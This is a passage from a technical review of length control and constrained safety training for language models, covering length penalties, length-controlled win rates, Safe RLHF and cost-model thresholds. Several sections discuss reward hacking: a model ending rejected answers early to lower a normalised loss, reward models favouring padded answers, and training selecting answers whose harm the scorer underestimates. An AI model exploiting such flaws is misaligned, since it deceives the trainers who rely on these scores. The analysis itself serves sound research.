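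| Method | MATH-500: correct, tokens | AIME 2024: correct, tokens | Five tests: correct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.1%, 5,534 | 28.5%, 16,590 | 48.6%, 10,280 |
| L1-Max | 83.5%, 3,337 | 21.7%, 4,093 | 48.5%, 3,215 |
| ALP | 80.5%, 1,435 | 37.9%, 8,084 | 53.4%, 3,979 |
| PALU | 85.3%, 1,502 | 40.0%, 7,132 | 56.2%, 3,537 |

PALU and L1-Max used similar numbers of tokens overall, but PALU used less than half as many as L1-Max on MATH-500 and 74% more on AIME, and it was more accurate on both. ALP divided its tokens much as PALU did, so most of the benefit seems to come from letting length vary at all. On Minerva, however, PALU's accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.2%.

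A second experiment mixed mathematics, logic and science questions. Two baselines used the same 8,000-token target for every subject, one by lowering a cap in stages and the other by penalising answers beyond that length. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PALU shortened answers in all three subjects. Both baselines shortened the mathematics and logic answers but had little effect on the science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens.

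PALU's weak point is its floor on the solve rate. With eight samples per question, a floor of 0.8 requires at least seven correct answers. A question that the model really solves 80% of the time meets the floor only about half the time, so its cap may shrink after one pass and return to 16,000 after the next. A question that it solves 30% of the time almost never meets the floor, so the hard-but-short problem would keep the maximum cap throughout.

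A common floor on reward also gives each task enough tokens to reach the same quality, which the worked example showed to be inefficient. To reach a reward of 0.8, the factual question needs 32 tokens and the explanation needs 322. At that point, one more token would raise the reward by 0.01 for the factual answer and by 0.001 for the explanation. This inefficiency matters less for a school arithmetic problem, whose answer is either right or wrong, than for a request where a slightly longer answer can be slightly better.

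### Requests without a solve rate

For a request such as travel advice or a short story, one cannot sample answers and count the share that "solved" it. Peng and colleagues name such tasks as a limit of their method because efficiency is more subjective there. Yet most of the length that preference training adds is in answers to these requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models with a reward model on different kinds of prompt. Answers to open-ended requests averaged 400 tokens after training on mathematics, 528 on web questions and 729 on chat.

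Weng and colleagues' method takes its reference length from the answers that score above their group's average, so it needs no pass mark. The bonus for shorter good answers is proportional to the spread of scores in the group. If scores on one prompt are spread half as widely as on another, the bonus is half as large, so the prompts don't need to share a scale.

Their results on separate tasks show why this matters. The table, calculated from their scores, gives the share of the quality gain from ordinary training that each model kept when answers were about a third shorter on average.

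| Model and task | GR3 | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hard prompts | 27% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, creative writing | 91% | 107% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, hard prompts | 68% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, creative writing | 95% | 104% |

Using the same GR3 strength for all prompts preserved nearly all of the gain on creative writing but lost much of the gain on hard prompts. Part of this difference may arise because the two kinds of answers were shortened by different amounts, since the lengths match only on average.

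The method still relies on the reward model to set a suitable length. Suppose four explanations in the worked example have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and the two longest have above-average rewards. The reference is then 450 tokens, and the 400-token answer gets the bonus. This is reasonable if the extra text is useful, but if the reward model simply rewards length, the reference is the average length of the most padded answers.

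#### Estimating a suitable length in advance

Some users state the length they want, such as "two sentences" or "under 100 words", and a program can check whether the answer complies. IFEval, a test of instruction following on which Feng and colleagues evaluated their model, includes such limits. Pardinas and colleagues trained on about 95,000 prompts with checkable instructions and set the reward to the share of instructions that an answer satisfied. The same approach could replace the general length penalty whenever a prompt contains an explicit limit.

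Most prompts contain no such limit, so the trainer has to infer one. Pardinas and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 that predict a token budget for a reasoning problem. For open-ended requests, a trainer could fit a similar predictor to the lengths of good human-written answers and use its output as the reference y′. Preferred answers from ordinary preference data would be a worse source because the annotators' preference for longer answers would bias the estimate.

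A trainer could get better evidence by showing readers several versions of an answer, from full to heavily cut, and asking for the shortest that still meets their need. Collecting these judgements for a few thousand prompts of different kinds would show how much suitable lengths vary between tasks and between readers. If readers of the same prompt disagree widely, a single predicted length will suit few of them, so a range is a better target.

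Errors in the estimate do harm in both directions. In the worked example, 322 tokens is the best length for an explanation at a penalty of 0.001 per token. If the predicted length is 161 and the policy stays within it, the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.55. If the prediction is 644, the policy uses all 644 tokens, because each extra token still adds a little reward. A small penalty on every token limits this excess. At 0.0005 per token, the explanation stops at 461 tokens even with the 644-token allowance. The trainer can then set generous allowances, so that fewer answers lose content when the prediction is too low.

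## Checking that answers have not become too short

A length penalty or budget over-corrects when it makes answers shorter than the task needs. Missing steps or lower scores are evidence of over-correction, but a low token count alone doesn't prove it. In one experiment on Stack, Singhal and colleagues trained a policy whose answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 after ordinary PPO. The judges still preferred the shorter answers to ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons.

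### Five checks on the trained model

The easiest check is to look at the distribution of lengths for each type of prompt. As the worked example showed, answers can average 200 tokens overall even when the explanations are far too short. Within each type, the trainer should look at the shortest tenth of answers, because the mean can stay steady while a few answers shrink to a single line.

The next check compares quality within length bands, as Singhal and colleagues did with their 20-token buckets. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) evaluates models this way, comparing answers only when their lengths fall in the same interval. It divides what judges respond to into desirability, which covers correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. If quality drops within a band, the policy has started to write worse text,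 not just shorter text.

Comparing rewards within each length band can't detect lost information, because an answer that loses content moves to a lower band. Suppose a penalty shortens every explanation in the worked example from 322 tokens to 102. The reward falls from 0.80 to 0.40, but any 102-token explanation from the old model would also have scored 0.40, so the comparison shows no change.

Finding omissions requires a list of what each answer must contain. For a question about a painkiller, the list might include the dose, the daily maximum and who should avoid the drug. Someone writes the lists before seeing any answers, and then people or a language model mark which points the old and new models' answers cover. Judges can do this, since those in Soumik's test nearly always preferred a complete answer to a cut-off copy.

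Unfinished answers need a separate count. Some stop because they reach the cap on generated tokens, and software can detect these because they lack the end-of-answer marker. Others end normally but too soon, for instance after giving two of three promised reasons, and someone has to read the answers to find them.

The last check is whether the model still performs well on tasks outside its training. In *ExpThink*, a paper on shortening mathematical reasoning, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on other subjects. One method, LC-R1, had roughly halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to programming problems, and accuracy on them fell from 12.8% to 9.5%. Accuracy rose on the two tests of science and general knowledge, so the average over all three tests improved and did not show the loss on programming.

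### Why a win rate alone can mislead

A win rate also reflects the judge's length preference, so a penalised model that wins 45% of comparisons with its unpenalised version is not necessarily worse. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compares their choices with those of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

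In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared two models' reasoning on problems that both had solved. The newly trained model won 82.7% of comparisons when its reasoning was much shorter than the other model's and 20.0% when it was much longer. The shorter reasoning may have been better, so this doesn't prove that the judge was biased towards brevity. But because it might be, a trainer could not use such a judge to show that a length penalty had done no harm.

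A trainer can measure a judge's length bias before relying on the judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses pairs of answers with a known right choice. It takes the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy when the shorter answer is right. A judge with 90% accuracy when the longer answer is right and 70% when the shorter one is right has a length bias of +20 points. A negative result means the judge favours shorter answers.

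The pairs should resemble the answers the judge will see. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that, on three of its six datasets, four strong judges became less accurate as outputs grew longer, but some became more accurate on a dataset of subjective preferences.

### Length-controlled win rates

The usual statistical remedy is the length-controlled win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on prompt x are

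(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term represents the general strength of the two models. In the second, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh levels off so that very large differences count little more than large ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and average the predicted probability of a win over all prompts.

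To test the adjustment, they asked models to answer concisely, as usual, or in as much detail as possible.

| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

The adjustment removes most of the benefit of writing longer answers. It also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

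#### Whether the adjustment can reward short answers

The adjusted figure is based on the assumption that answers should be compared at equal length, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. The adjustment is also meant to remove the whole link between length and winning, so if short answers lose because they leave out content, the regression can attribute those losses to length and discount them.

Dubois and colleagues showed this with an attack that cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on the size of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's weakness first. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

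An over-corrected model can produce the same pattern by accident. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, on which the model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win half the time. The other half ask for explanations, and the model's answers to these are far too short and win 10% of the time. The raw win rate is 30%, but if the regression attributes the whole difference to length, the length-controlled win rate is 50%. A trainer should therefore report both rates and the answer lengths for each type of prompt.

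The simpler alternatives also have weaknesses. Averaging a model's win rates on prompts where its answer was longer and on prompts where it was shorter raised the truncated model's score by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference raised it by only 3.6 points, but gave models more credit for long answers.

#### Current versions

The AlpacaEval adjustment remains in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, reports both the raw and the length-controlled rate under the official procedure.

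The voting website Arena uses a related method called *style control*, which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, introduced in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extend the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots to include the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divide the length difference by the answers' combined length, so a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect of these features.

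AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, but Arena fits one for all models, so one model's truncated answers would hardly change Arena's estimate. A model with short answers still gets the average credit for brevity, regardless of what those answers omit. Li and colleagues warn that length and substance may rise together, for example when an answer includes its reasoning.

The effect of length also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in chat. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases in a new source of votes, one of which favoured the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another live leaderboard, which controls for loading time as well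 as length and formatting.

### When long correct answers earn nothing

Bian and colleagues showed how quickly a harsh length rule can damage a model. In their experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 if it was at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer found so far in training for that problem. A longer correct answer earned a smaller reward, and a wrong answer earned 0. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four values of the smaller reward.

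| Reward for long correct answers | AIME 2024: correct, tokens | MATH-500: correct, tokens | Minerva: correct, tokens | Five tests: correct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9%, 12,019 | 81.0%, 4,636 | 26.8%, 6,347 | 47.8%, 8,038 |
| 0 | 7.9%, 1,510 | 43.6%, 314 | 18.4%, 224 | 26.0%, 707 |
| 0.3 | 16.9%, 2,781 | 70.4%, 651 | 24.6%, 602 | 40.5%, 1,406 |
| 0.5 | 28.8%, 5,350 | 82.2%, 1,417 | 29.0%, 1,761 | 49.8%, 2,901 |
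| 0.7 | 35.8%, 7,557 | 84.8%, 2,343 | 26.1%, 3,104 | 52.2%, 4,498 |

A long correct answer that gets a reward of 0 scores the same as a wrong one, and accuracy on the five tests fell by almost half. The length limit probably made this worse because it can only fall. After the model gets a problem right by luck with a short answer, a fully reasoned solution to that problem may never earn a reward again.

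The collapsed model scored best on a common measure of efficiency. Bian and colleagues divide accuracy by length in thousands of tokens, which gives 7.2 for the starting model, 23.3 at a reward of 0.5 and 61.4 for the collapsed model, at a reward of 0. Any such ratio can favor over-correction, because it rises whenever length falls by a larger proportion than accuracy.

They recommend 0.5 and call 0.7 impractical because its answers are more than 50% longer. But 0.7 gave the highest average accuracy and still used 44% fewer tokens than the starting model. A trainer without a tight budget could reasonably prefer 0.7.

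Another run kept the reward at 0.5 but used GRPO's usual division by the spread of the scores. Average accuracy rose from 47.8% to 48.5%, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 26.8% to 22.9% on Minerva. A gain of more than seven points on AIME offset much of these losses, so the average alone would not have revealed them.

It also matters when accuracy is measured. With the recommended reward, accuracy during training dipped around steps 100 to 150, when the length limits were tightening fastest, and then recovered. Looking only at a checkpoint from that period would have made the drop seem permanent.

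### Balancing preference pairs by length

A trainer can also try to remove length bias from the preference data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in bins of 10 tokens. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded some of the pairs with the longer preferred answer until the numbers matched.

| Reward model | WebGPT: correlation, accuracy | Stack: correlation, accuracy | RLCD: correlation, accuracy |
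|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72, 61.5% | 0.55, 70% | 0.67, 80% |
| Balanced pairs | −0.13, 52.6% | −0.09, 61.9% | 0.62, 73.1% |
| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35, 62.5% | 0.37, 72.6% | 0.43, 80% |

On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the correlation between reward and length, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance and less accurate than always choosing the longer answer. Balancing removes a clue that partly reflects quality, and it also shrinks the dataset. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these lowered the accuracy.

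The method in the last row is gentler. It adds training pairs that rank an answer to the prompt, even one that annotators rejected, above a good answer to a different prompt. This trains the reward model to score relevance, which can't be judged from length. The method lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 after ordinary PPO, and won 49% of comparisons against the ordinary PPO answers.

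Balancing worked better for the policy on Stack, where it produced the 148-token answers described above. A less accurate reward model can therefore train a better policy, at least according to these judges. On RLCD, the policy gave shorter answers, averaging 82 tokens instead of 94, but won only 44% of comparisons.

### How length normalisation can encourage early stopping

Some preference losses divide an answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers don't dominate training. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, show that this scales each answer's contribution to the gradient by 1/|y|. Each token in a 400-token answer then has a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer, other things equal. In their experiments, models trained with length-normalised DPO consistently wrote shorter answers than models trained with ordinary DPO.

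SimPO, a widely used loss of this kind, also drops the reference model:

minimise −E log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ ).

The constant γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that normalisation gives the model a way to lower this loss without learning what makes an answer bad:

1. An answer's score is its average log-probability per token.
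2. Later tokens in coherent text tend to be easier to predict, because more of the context is already there.
3. Cutting an answer short removes these easy tokens and lowers its average.
4. The loss falls whenever the rejected answer's score falls.
5. The model can therefore lower the loss by ending poor answers early.

Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer each have 200 tokens. In both, the first 50 tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5 and the other 150 average −0.9, so both answers score −1.05. If the rejected answer stops after 50 tokens, its score drops to −1.5. With β = 2 and no margin, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34, although the model has learned nothing about the rejected answer's faults.

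The argument is plausible but incomplete. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that length and predictability are linked. Their evidence is that longer answers tend to have lower average uncertainty, which doesn't show what happens when one answer gets shorter. Training on stored pairs also can't change the length of a rejected answer. It can only make an early ending more probable, which takes probability away from the words that follow. The model can exploit the shortcut more easily when it writes new answers between rounds.

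Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss for each answer in the training data:

λ · P(end at |y|) · max(0, T − |y|).

P is the probability of ending the answer where it ends, T is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the longest answer has 300 tokens, the penalty for ending an answer at 100 tokens is proportional to 200, the difference in length. The penalty also applies to preferred answers, so it discourages short answers even when they are the best ones.

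In these tests, models trained with SimPO tended to give terse answers, and raising λ made the answers longer. A moderate λ of about 0.00005 gave the best balance of scores. The full method scored higher than SimPO on the length-controlled measure, but it also trains on more than two answers per prompt, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Anyone training with a normalised loss should check whether the lowest-scoring answers are also those that shortened most.

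### Correcting reward models in both directions

Correcting a reward model for length can also go too far. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracts it from each score. This improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, but the subtraction removes any credit longer answers get for useful content.

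In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) try to keep that credit where a prompt calls for it. Their reward model has three outputs: a quality score q, a length score l, and a weight p that depends only on the prompt. The reward is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y).

Training fits this total to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Extra terms in the loss push the correlation between q and token count towards zero, raise the correlation between l and token count, and keep the two scores from relying on the same features. The model can then learn a large p for a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" and a small p for a narrow factual question.

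They trained on WebGPT and compared the result with an ordinary reward model, length balancing, and Odin, which also separates quality from length but discards the length score. In the table, length bias is the signed measure described earlier, calculated from their error rates. The win and loss columns show how GPT-4o judged each trained policy against the one from the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Length bias | Policy's mean tokens | Wins | Losses |
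|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | +45 points | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | −7 | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −6 | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Bu and colleagues | 63.2% | +16 | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, so balancing produced answers much shorter than the starting model's, and they lost far more often than they won. Bu and colleagues' policy gave shorter answers than the ordinary policy and still won more often, which a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain.

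The overall correlation between reward and length was −0.02, yet the reward model was clearly more accurate when the longer answer was right. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a reward model is equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer is right.

Their method was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on a set of dialogues (65.1% compared with 63.4%), but between 0.3 and 1.7 points less accurate on Stack and with two other base models. It beat balancing and Odin in all four tests. They call a pair "length-sensitive" simply because the longer answer won, so the results don't establish that the model can identify which questions need long answers.

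### Symptoms and changes to try

The right change depends on which check failed.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Fixed penalty | Target length | Reference-relative budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length is right, but explanations are too short | Prompts need different lengths | Use a smaller α for those prompts | Give each prompt type its own B and λ | Lengthen poor references or raise k |
| Length collapses early in training | The penalty outweighs the reward | Lower α, or limit the total penalty | Lower η, cap λ, or charge only for excess | Fix the references, or set a floor under a moving average |
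| Needed points are missing, but the win rate is steady | The judge or reward model favours brevity | Measure its length bias, then lower α | Raise B after checking the judge | Use complete human-written answers as references |
| Answers stop before they finish | The cap is too low, or a normalised loss rewards early endings | Raise the cap, or change the loss | Raise the cap and measure full lengths again | Set the cap well above the largest allowance |
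| Accuracy falls on hard questions | Long correct answers score no better than wrong ones | Keep α below the limit for the longest useful answers | Lower the ceiling on λ, or raise B | Limit the charge so that good long answers stay ahead |
| Scores fall only on tasks outside training | Those tasks need longer answers | Add them to training and choose α again | Add them with their own budget | Add them with suitable references |

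## Applying the same choice to traits other than length

No program can count harmful advice or flattery in an answer the way it counts tokens. Trainers who want to limit such traits train a second model on human judgements and use its score as the measurement. Harm is the most studied case, and the same three devices apply to it, with this score in place of the token count.

### What changes when a model scores the trait

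A learned score reflects the disagreements of the people who supplied the judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which describes the project behind the best-known harm score, reports that annotators agreed about safety 66.5% of the time. The project's harm models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly.

Random errors in harm scores mostly cancel in an average over many answers, but training selects for some of them. Suppose eight answers to a prompt are equally harmful, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the eight scores is about 1.4 below the true value on average. An update that favours low scores therefore favours answers whose harm the scorer underestimates.

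The errors also grow as the policy changes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this for a reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a stronger model in place of human judges. The two models agreed on 75.9% of comparisons for answers that kept to word choices found in the reward model's training data, and on 58.1% for answers that did not. Answers of the second kind became more common as the policy was trained. A harm score learned from similar data should have the same weakness.

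Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes none of the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions, so a limit such as "mean harm at most 0" means nothing until something else fixes the zero. Even then, a constraint guarantees only the score, and the real level of harm depends on how accurately the scorer rates the trained policy's answers.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues asked annotators which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harm comparisons and safety labels. The cost model's training included an extra loss of −log σ(C) for an unsafe answer and −log σ(−C) for a safe one, where C is the cost.

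The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. If the score were well calibrated, a cost of −3 would mean a 95% chance that annotators call the answer safe.

The team wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the mean cost and let a primal-dual method set the multiplier. As with length, low-cost answers can then offset a bad one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. The team lowered the limit from zero in the first of three training rounds to −3 in the other two, which left less room for harmful answers.

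Training started from Alpaca-7B, which often complied with harmful requests. Human reviewers flagged 53.1% of its answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round of training. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These judgements are better evidence than a low score from the cost model, because that model guided the training. They don't isolate the effect of the multiplier, though, since each round also added new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

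#### The comparison with fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai, Pan and colleagues trained other models on reward − ν · cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two qualities better but improved them less than the adaptive run did. The team plots the win rates but doesn't list the values.

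The methods also differed in the relative strength of the KL penalty. The adaptive method divides the combined score by 1 + λ, which makes it a weighted average of reward and negative cost, so the KL penalty keeps the same strength relative to that score whatever the multiplier. The formula for fixed weights doesn't divide by 1 + ν. At ν = 100, the KL penalty is about 50 times weaker than the adaptive method would make it at the same weight, so some of the damage there may come from drift. At ν = 1 the two methods match, so the KL penalty can't explain why the adaptive run did better than the run with that fixed weight.

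A fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would have been a stronger baseline, as it would be for length. The team also had to choose settings for the adaptive method. Between rounds, they changed the multiplier's starting value and raised its step size from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Charging only for a mean above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but drop the multiplier. Apart from the KL penalty, their objective is

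maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − κ · max(0, E[ c(x, y) ] − d),

where c is the cost, d is the limit and κ is a fixed weight. The penalty is zero while the mean cost is at or below d. A plain weighted sum charges for cost at every level, so a larger weight always pushes the mean lower.

The worked example with factual questions and explanations shows the difference. The budget is again a mean of 200 tokens, and the correct multiplier for it is 0.001.

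| Weight | Mean length, charge on every token | Mean length, charge on the mean's excess over 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 276 | 276 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.002 | 124 | 200 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 200 |

Once the weight is above 0.001, the penalty for exceeding the budget is larger than the reward from the extra length, and below the budget no penalty pushes answers shorter. Because the penalty applies to the mean length, explanations can still use the tokens that factual answers save. LACONIC's clipped cost doesn't allow this because it applies to each answer separately.

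*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that if the objective is concave, the limit is convex and some policy is strictly within it, any weight above the optimal multiplier gives exactly the constrained solution, so the trainer needs only a lower bound on the weight. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) brought this type of penalty into safe reinforcement learning. It notes that squared penalties and logarithmic barriers lack this advantage because they need a penalty that grows without bound.

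The drawback is that the penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to κ. The best policy often lies at this kink, and gradient-based training needs accurate slopes. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) therefore replaces the kink with a smooth curve.

#### How much the guarantee promises

Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the optimal policy's mean cost at most ε above the limit. That policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy inside the limit. The proof assumes that this best policy's reward is not negative. A learned reward can be negative, and the weight then has to be at least 2R/ε.

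That correction is easy, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Their settings clip scores at 50 and use a weight of 20, so the corrected bound allows an excess of 5, even though the cost only ranges from 0 to 1. The *Central Path* result is sharper, but it depends on the optimal multiplier, which the trainer rarely knows. Pandit and colleagues also acknowledge that their limit applies to the mean and not to each answer, so "certifiable" overstates their result.

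Noise weakens the penalty's other attraction, which is that any sufficiently large weight should work. The training code applies the penalty only when the mean cost of a small batch is over the limit, and some batches are over by chance. Suppose a weight of 2 would be just enough to hold the mean at the limit, but κ is 20. The pressures balance when roughly one batch in ten is over the limit, which puts the true mean about 1.3 standard errors below it. With κ = 30, the margin grows to about 1.5 standard errors. A larger weight therefore keeps the policy further below the limit, unlike in the table.

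The weight also mattered in their experiments. When it varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe. At 30, the cost model scored every answer as safe, but many answers became much less helpful. They chose 20 by trial and say the right value depends on the task.

#### What the experiments separate

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the objective. Their cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained all four combinations of old and new cost model and objective. People then judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test, and to a sample of the team's own prompts.

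| Cost model, objective | JailbreakBench: safe, safe and helpful | Own prompts: safe, safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, adaptive multiplier | 57.0%, 47.0% | 64.0%, 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF, penalty on excess | 67.5%, 62.5% | 70.3%, 63.0% |
| New, adaptive multiplier | 71.0%, 64.5% | 75.3%, 65.6% |
| New, penalty on excess | 91.5%, 85.5% | 93.6%, 90.3% |

On JailbreakBench, changing only the objective added 10.5 points of safety with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. Changing only the cost model added 14 points with the old objective and 24 with the new one. The choice of cost model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between a penalty and a multiplier. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, ranked the four trained models in the same order.

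It is less clear that the new objective's gain came from penalizing only the excess over the limit. The settings list the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5, although the new cost can't be negative. If those values are correct, the mean cost is always over the limit, so the penalty never switches off and the method is a plain weighted sum with a weight of 20. If the minus sign is a mistake, the limit allows a mean probability of harm of 40% or 50%, which would not by itself explain why more than 90% of answers were safe. Comparing against a plain weighted sum with the same weight and cost model would have settled this, but it isn't among the four combinations.

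Their case against the older cost model is also mixed. They argue that comparisons outnumber labels and can push a safe answer's cost above zero. In their example, the safe answer is always compared with an even safer one, whose cost is −0.9. But the loss that Dai, Pan and colleagues print includes labels for both answers in every pair, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. Under that loss, the answer in the example ends with a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

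The measurements are stronger evidence. On 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's test data, the older cost model flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe, while the new one, trained on the same data, flagged 22 of them. The older model's accuracy was therefore 58%, but Dai, Pan and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for their own versions. A different model version or cut-off may explain the gap. The two teams also disagree about classifiers. Dai, Pan and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using their cost model.

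### Getting the final policy to converge

The theory has long had a gap for trainers who keep the multiplier. The guarantee for ordinary updates covers only the average of all the policies that training passes through, but trainers release the last one.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two numbers, x and y. One update changes x to raise the product xy, and the other changes y to lower it, much as the updates to the policy and the multiplier work in opposite directions. The solution is x = y = 0, but each pair of steps of size a multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + a²), so x and y spiral outwards.

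Their *optimistic* method updates the multiplier using an estimate of the next violation instead of the current violation g. The estimate is 2g − g_prev, where g_prev is the previous violation. Because this equals g + (g − g_prev), the update is the same as the damped one described for length, with κ = η. In their language model experiments, they apply this update to log λ.

When every policy is available, the distance between the final policy and the optimum provably shrinks by a constant factor with each step. With a real network, the final policy gets only close to the optimum, and how close depends on the errors in each update.

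The demonstrations use large step sizes, which favours the new method. In one example, a policy chooses between two answers and is allowed to give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates diverged and optimistic ones converged. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that ordinary updates would also converge, though slowly, if both step sizes were below about 0.24.

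For the language-model test, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They set the policy's learning rate about five times as high as Dai, Pan and colleagues had, and the multiplier's step size at least twelve times as high, to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended with worse safety scores. The models that guided training also scored the results, so the experiment is evidence that the optimistic version is more stable, but not that its answers are less harmful. Still, the change to the multiplier's update is easy to try because it only requires storing one previous violation.

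### Choosing a threshold on a learned score

A trainer knows what a 200-token answer looks like, but not how harmful answers with a mean cost of −3 would be. One way to find out is to have people label answers at several cost levels as harmful or harmless. The trainer can then pick the level at which the share of harmful answers is acceptable.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, work with rewards that training should raise, and look instead for the point where raising them further stops improving quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the human speaker's reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They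 measured quality with an average of other measures of overlap and variety that were not used in training.

They first trained models on each reward alone, five times each, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell as either reward increased. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and found its peak at 0.23 for wording and 0.48 for intent. These values differ from the peaks for each reward alone because the two rewards are correlated.

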